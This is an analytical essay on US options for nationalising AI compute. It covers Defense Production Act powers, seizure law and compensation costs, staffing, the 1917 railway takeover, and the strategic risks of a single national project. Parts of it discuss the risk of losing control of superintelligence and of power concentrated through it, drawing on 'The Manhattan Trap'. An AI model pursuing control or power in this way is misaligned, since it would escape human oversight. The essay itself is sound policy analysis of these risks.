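The stake would matter more to whoever managed it, who would face the same conflict as the OpenAI Foundation. At the October 2025 valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $25 billion, so a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund $2.5 billion. A unitary government would weigh that loss against the lives the rule might save, but a fund manager whose job was to earn a return would have reason to lobby against the rule. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions this kind of regulatory conflict. Small stakes could therefore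 divide the government further without changing companies' decisions.

### What the president can do without Congress

The Defense Production Act is the most obvious law for taking control of compute, but it does not extend to ownership. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its main powers, which fall under three titles. Title I lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes powers to gather information, which Biden used for his reporting rules, and to set up voluntary agreements among companies.

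The government uses the priority power routinely. The power to allocate goes much further, and during the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper. In principle a president might use it to decide who gets AI chips. But Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used it since then, and that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. The president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

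These powers are better suited to speeding up AI development than to slowing it down. A president who wanted a pause would have to argue that training fewer models promoted national defence. Voluntary agreements might be more useful, because companies that join one get a defence against antitrust suits. Without owning anything, the government might be able to give companies some of the protection they lacked when subscribers sued them in September. It would still need to show that the agreement served national defence, and companies could refuse to join.

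The original Act did allow the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers to control prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining powers are also temporary. They lapsed for a time in autumn 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of a stopgap funding law, moves the date to 11 December. Trump signed the funding law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

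Congress may also narrow the Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would confine the priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would be weak, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. Bill text before Congress would set a stricter limit. It would bar the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days, so a long pause in AI training couldn't rely on that power.

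A president might try to seize data centres without relying on the Act. Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to seize them. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies in labour disputes. The requisition power still existed in 1952, but the government had found its procedure too slow. A president who seized data centres today would have a weaker case than Truman, because Congress has since let that power lapse.

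A few narrower laws do allow seizure. One from 1948 lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, and another lets the president take over communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Lawyers might try to stretch these laws to cover data centres. But the government would almost certainly need a new statute to hold most of the country's AI compute for years. The president and Congress would then bargain before nationalisation, and the result would probably shape the law's aims.

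### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the market price. The government must also pay when it takes property temporarily. When the Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as the use of the building and machines.

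Stopping a business from operating can cost a government much less than taking it over. In 1942 the US government ordered gold mines to close so that the miners would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines. If the aim is to slow AI development, limiting training runs by statute would therefore probably cost the government far less than seizing the data centres.

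Seizure would also involve many owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a government that took over only those two companies would get their models and contracts but few of the machines. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX and specialised firms such as CoreWeave own much of the hardware, and some of them rent their buildings or have borrowed against the chips. Local utilities regulated by state commissions supply most of the electricity, so state governments would still have some influence over a federal data centre.

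A rough estimate of the cost can start with spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. They spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and at the start of 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. This estimate assumes that three quarters of the spending is for AI, that equipment bought in 2025 has lost a fifth of its value, and that three quarters of the total is in the United States.

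| Billions of dollars | Bought in 2025 | Bought in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All buildings and equipment | 410 | 650 |
| For AI | 308 | 488 |
| Value now | 246 | 488 |
| In the United States | 185 | 366 |

The government would owe these four companies about $550 billion. If half of the spending was for AI and 60% of the assets were in the country, the figure would fall to about $290 billion. If those shares were 90% and 85%, it would rise to about $750 billion. The estimate omits older equipment, other owners, power stations, and compensation for lost business.

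Congress could afford this, since the middle figure is well below a year's defence spending. But it is far more than the government has ever put into the Defense Production Act. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act's programmes since 2020, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and the Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for 2027. The government would also have to replace the chips as they aged. If they lost a fifth of their value each year, keeping the stock's value steady would cost about $110 billion a year.

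The government's share of compute would soon shrink in any case. If it seized all existing machines today and total compute doubled every year, it would hold half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. To keep control, it would have to take over new purchases as well. Most of the best chips are made in Taiwan, in factories that the American government has no legal power to seize.

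Some of the existing compute is also abroad. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, though its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the total. American companies own or rent data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf. Washington could order those companies to hand over control, but the host governments could refuse to cooperate, or seize the data centres for themselves.

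### Staff and customers

Owning the chips doesn't give a government the people who know how to use them. The government can't force researchers to work, and OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much power researchers can gain by threatening to leave. Most federal salaries stop at around $200,000, a small fraction of what leading AI researchers earn. Security rules would also exclude some researchers. In 2022 data, the think tank MacroPolo found that American institutions had about as many top AI researchers from China as from the United States. If a secret project turned the Chinese researchers away, some of them might go to work for the rival.

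Much of what researchers know is tacit, meaning they learned it through practice and have never fully written it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s and found that none succeeded from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. An AI company's code and records contain far more detail than a scientific paper, so a government might do better than those laboratories. It would also depend less on staff if AI models did most of the research. But even a few months of confusion during a takeover could use up a narrow lead.

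The government could avoid the salary limits by hiring a company to run the project. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory on contract during the Manhattan Project. But a contractor has its own interests, and it would know much more about the models than the officials supervising it. If the contractor were OpenAI or Google, the same people might still choose the safety precautions.

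Existing customers would be another source of conflict. A hospital or bank that relies on a model could lose access if the government moved its compute to other work. The Defense Production Act protects companies from lawsuits over contracts they break to comply with its orders, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists that protection among the few parts of the Act that don't expire. The customers might get nothing from the government either. In 1918 the government took a steel company's entire output for the war, and a firm called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. By the same reasoning, if the government took chips that Amazon rents to Anthropic, it might have to compensate only Amazon.

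### How China directs compute it doesn't own

China's government has less need to nationalise compute. Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own much of the country's AI hardware, and state-owned telecom operators have large data centres too. Beijing can influence all of them through permits, cheap electricity, Communist Party committees inside companies, and instructions about which chips to buy. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation also lets the authorities requisition civilian property with compensation.

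The Chinese state also sometimes uses tiny stakes to influence firms. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. That stake probably gave the state more influence than a non-voting 5% stake would give the US government.

China therefore has more of the control that nationalisation is supposed to provide, but its ministries, provinces and companies still conflict with one another. Its control is weaker over compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

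### When the United States took over its railways

A government that owned all the compute would no longer have to worry that Google would train a larger model because OpenAI had. But people could still disagree about how much to train, for whom, and with what precautions. The American railways are a good test of what happens to such disagreements, because the government took over a whole industry of private companies that competed for traffic and put one official in charge.

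By late 1917, after the United States had entered the First World War, its railways were close to a standstill, with loaded freight cars piling up near the eastern ports. The government had made this worse by letting the Army, the Navy and other agencies each mark their own shipments as urgent. On one busy stretch of the Pennsylvania Railroad, about 85% of the freight reportedly had priority, so the label was almost useless for deciding what to move first. The same could happen with compute if several agencies issued priority orders for it.

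President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways at the end of December 1917, under a law Congress had passed the year before. The companies kept legal title to the tracks and trains, and Congress guaranteed them payments based on their average earnings over three earlier years. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became director general. He pooled freight cars, shared terminals between companies, and cut duplicate passenger services. Congestion eased, though milder weather and new equipment also helped.

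The railways came much closer to being one player in moving war supplies. Competing companies had little reason to send traffic over a rival's shorter route, but McAdoo could order it.

Other conflicts moved into the government. Railway workers now negotiated wages with federal officials, who granted substantial raises. McAdoo increased freight rates by about a quarter, and state regulators fought the federal government in court over who could set rates. In 1919 a board in the Commerce Department agreed prices with the steel industry to steady the economy after the war. The government's own railway administration, which bought huge amounts of steel, refused to pay those prices because it thought they were too high, and the board soon disbanded.

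Agreement also weakened after the war. Unions wanted permanent public ownership, McAdoo wanted five more years of federal control, and the owners wanted their property back. Congress returned the railways in March 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion.

AI would be a harder case. Everyone knew what a railway was for, and officials could see whether the trains were moving. Judging whether an AI project was safe enough to continue would be much more difficult. The war also gave the railway administration a shared goal, whereas a superintelligence project might have one faction that wanted to beat China and another that wanted to slow down.

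### Disputes inside a national project

Suppose the government owns 100 units of compute. The armed forces want 60, the intelligence agencies 20, the Energy Department's laboratories 30, and the Commerce Department wants 40 to rent to American companies. These requests total 150 units, so someone has to reject 50. If the president can do that and everyone obeys, a modeller can use the president's payoffs. If the agencies can appeal to friends in Congress, they have the independent allies that Bendor and Hammond thought would force a president to bargain.

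Each agency would also have a reason to oppose a pause that left its own machines idle. A project director who expected to become famous for building superintelligence would, much like a chief executive with 2% of the shares, gain most of the glory and bear little of the harm.

Members of Congress would care where the data centres went. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the government was spending $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025 for purchases under the Defense Production Act. In October 2026, $42 million went to a gas pipeline backed by a Republican congressman in a very close race. A few days earlier, the Energy Department had announced up to $50 million for power lines at an event attended by another Republican candidate. The vice-president announced help for a Texas oil refinery during a trip to campaign for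 a Senate candidate.

Officials said that these projects would improve national security and lower prices, and the timing doesn't prove that votes decided which ones got the money. But the same pressures could affect a budget hundreds of times larger. As with the tax test, if the country acts as one player, moving a data centre to another congressional district without changing its cost or power shouldn't affect the country's policy on training.

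### The case for a single project

The best argument for a national project is that it would let the country use its lead for safety work. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, and three American companies are within a month of each other. A company that pauses for two months falls behind its domestic rivals, so none of them can use much of the eight months. A single project could pause for six months and still be ahead of China.

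A government that ran all the large data centres could also make promises about them to other countries, as it can about its nuclear weapons. It might protect the models from theft more easily too, with one set of security rules and fewer sites to guard.

The idea has some official support. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, but its aim was to win a race. A single body in charge could use a lead either to go faster or to be more careful. Theoretical models also give conflicting results on whether having fewer competitors reduces the risk.

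Reducing the number of projects would also have drawbacks. Several laboratories can try different approaches to safety and, like overlapping agencies, catch each other's errors. The American government created a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. It owned both laboratories and wanted them to compete. A government might likewise set up a rival laboratory within a national AI project, which could improve the project's work but would bring back part of the race.

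Companies can also refuse the government. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, officials had to defend their demands in public and in court, although the armed forces could still use AI from other companies that had reportedly accepted the terms. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, the same dispute could have stayed private, between employees and their superiors.

### Concentrated power and alarmed rivals

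Katzke and Futerman take this worry further in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, and argue that whoever controlled it, whether one company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same kind of advantage over everyone else at home. That would make a coup much easier. A race would increase the danger because the project would have to work quickly and in secret.

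Private companies could concentrate power in the same way, so this isn't an argument for leaving AI to them, but it does undermine the hope that a national project would make the country one player. If the project were controlled by a small group that nobody could overrule, the country might act consistently, but in pursuit of that group's goals.

Katzke and Futerman's other main objection is that China might attack the data centres before an American project succeeded. If superintelligence really would be decisive, China would see the project as a threat to its survival. They think the United States could avoid a serious risk of attack in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be very hard with a project of this size. Or China might think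 it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Better security wouldn't solve the problem. China can keep up without matching the investment if spies can steal the project's models, but it has a stronger reason to attack if they can't. Concentrating the work in a few secure places would also make it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman nevertheless explain why a rational state might go ahead. Suppose the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore accepts the 10% risk. An agreement that reduced the 20% chance to 5% would reverse the decision.

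Such an agreement needs less trust than people often suppose, at least with the payoffs in the paper. Its table doesn't match the text, apparently because two entries are swapped. The corrected table gives each country 10 if both hold back, 2 if that country races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If China thinks the United States will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. An American Manhattan Project could make racing the better choice for China by lowering its estimate of *p* from, say, 30% to 5%.

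This argument is strong against a national project meant to win, but weaker against public ownership in general. A government might nationalise compute to stop training, which would give China less to fear. But both kinds of takeover would look alike at first. Chinese officials would see the American government seizing data centres, and could only guess how it would use them or whether the next president would keep to that plan. They might also respond by merging China's AI companies, since a country's best strategy in a contest can be to unite its firms, whatever its rival does.

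Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, but their success would depend on which part of the government owned the compute. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. A data centre that only trains civilian models has few such secrets, so Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this work, suggest keeping the largest training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. A civilian agency could do that fairly easily, but the Pentagon would find it harder because it wants the models for its own operations. The Pentagon is also the department that threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.
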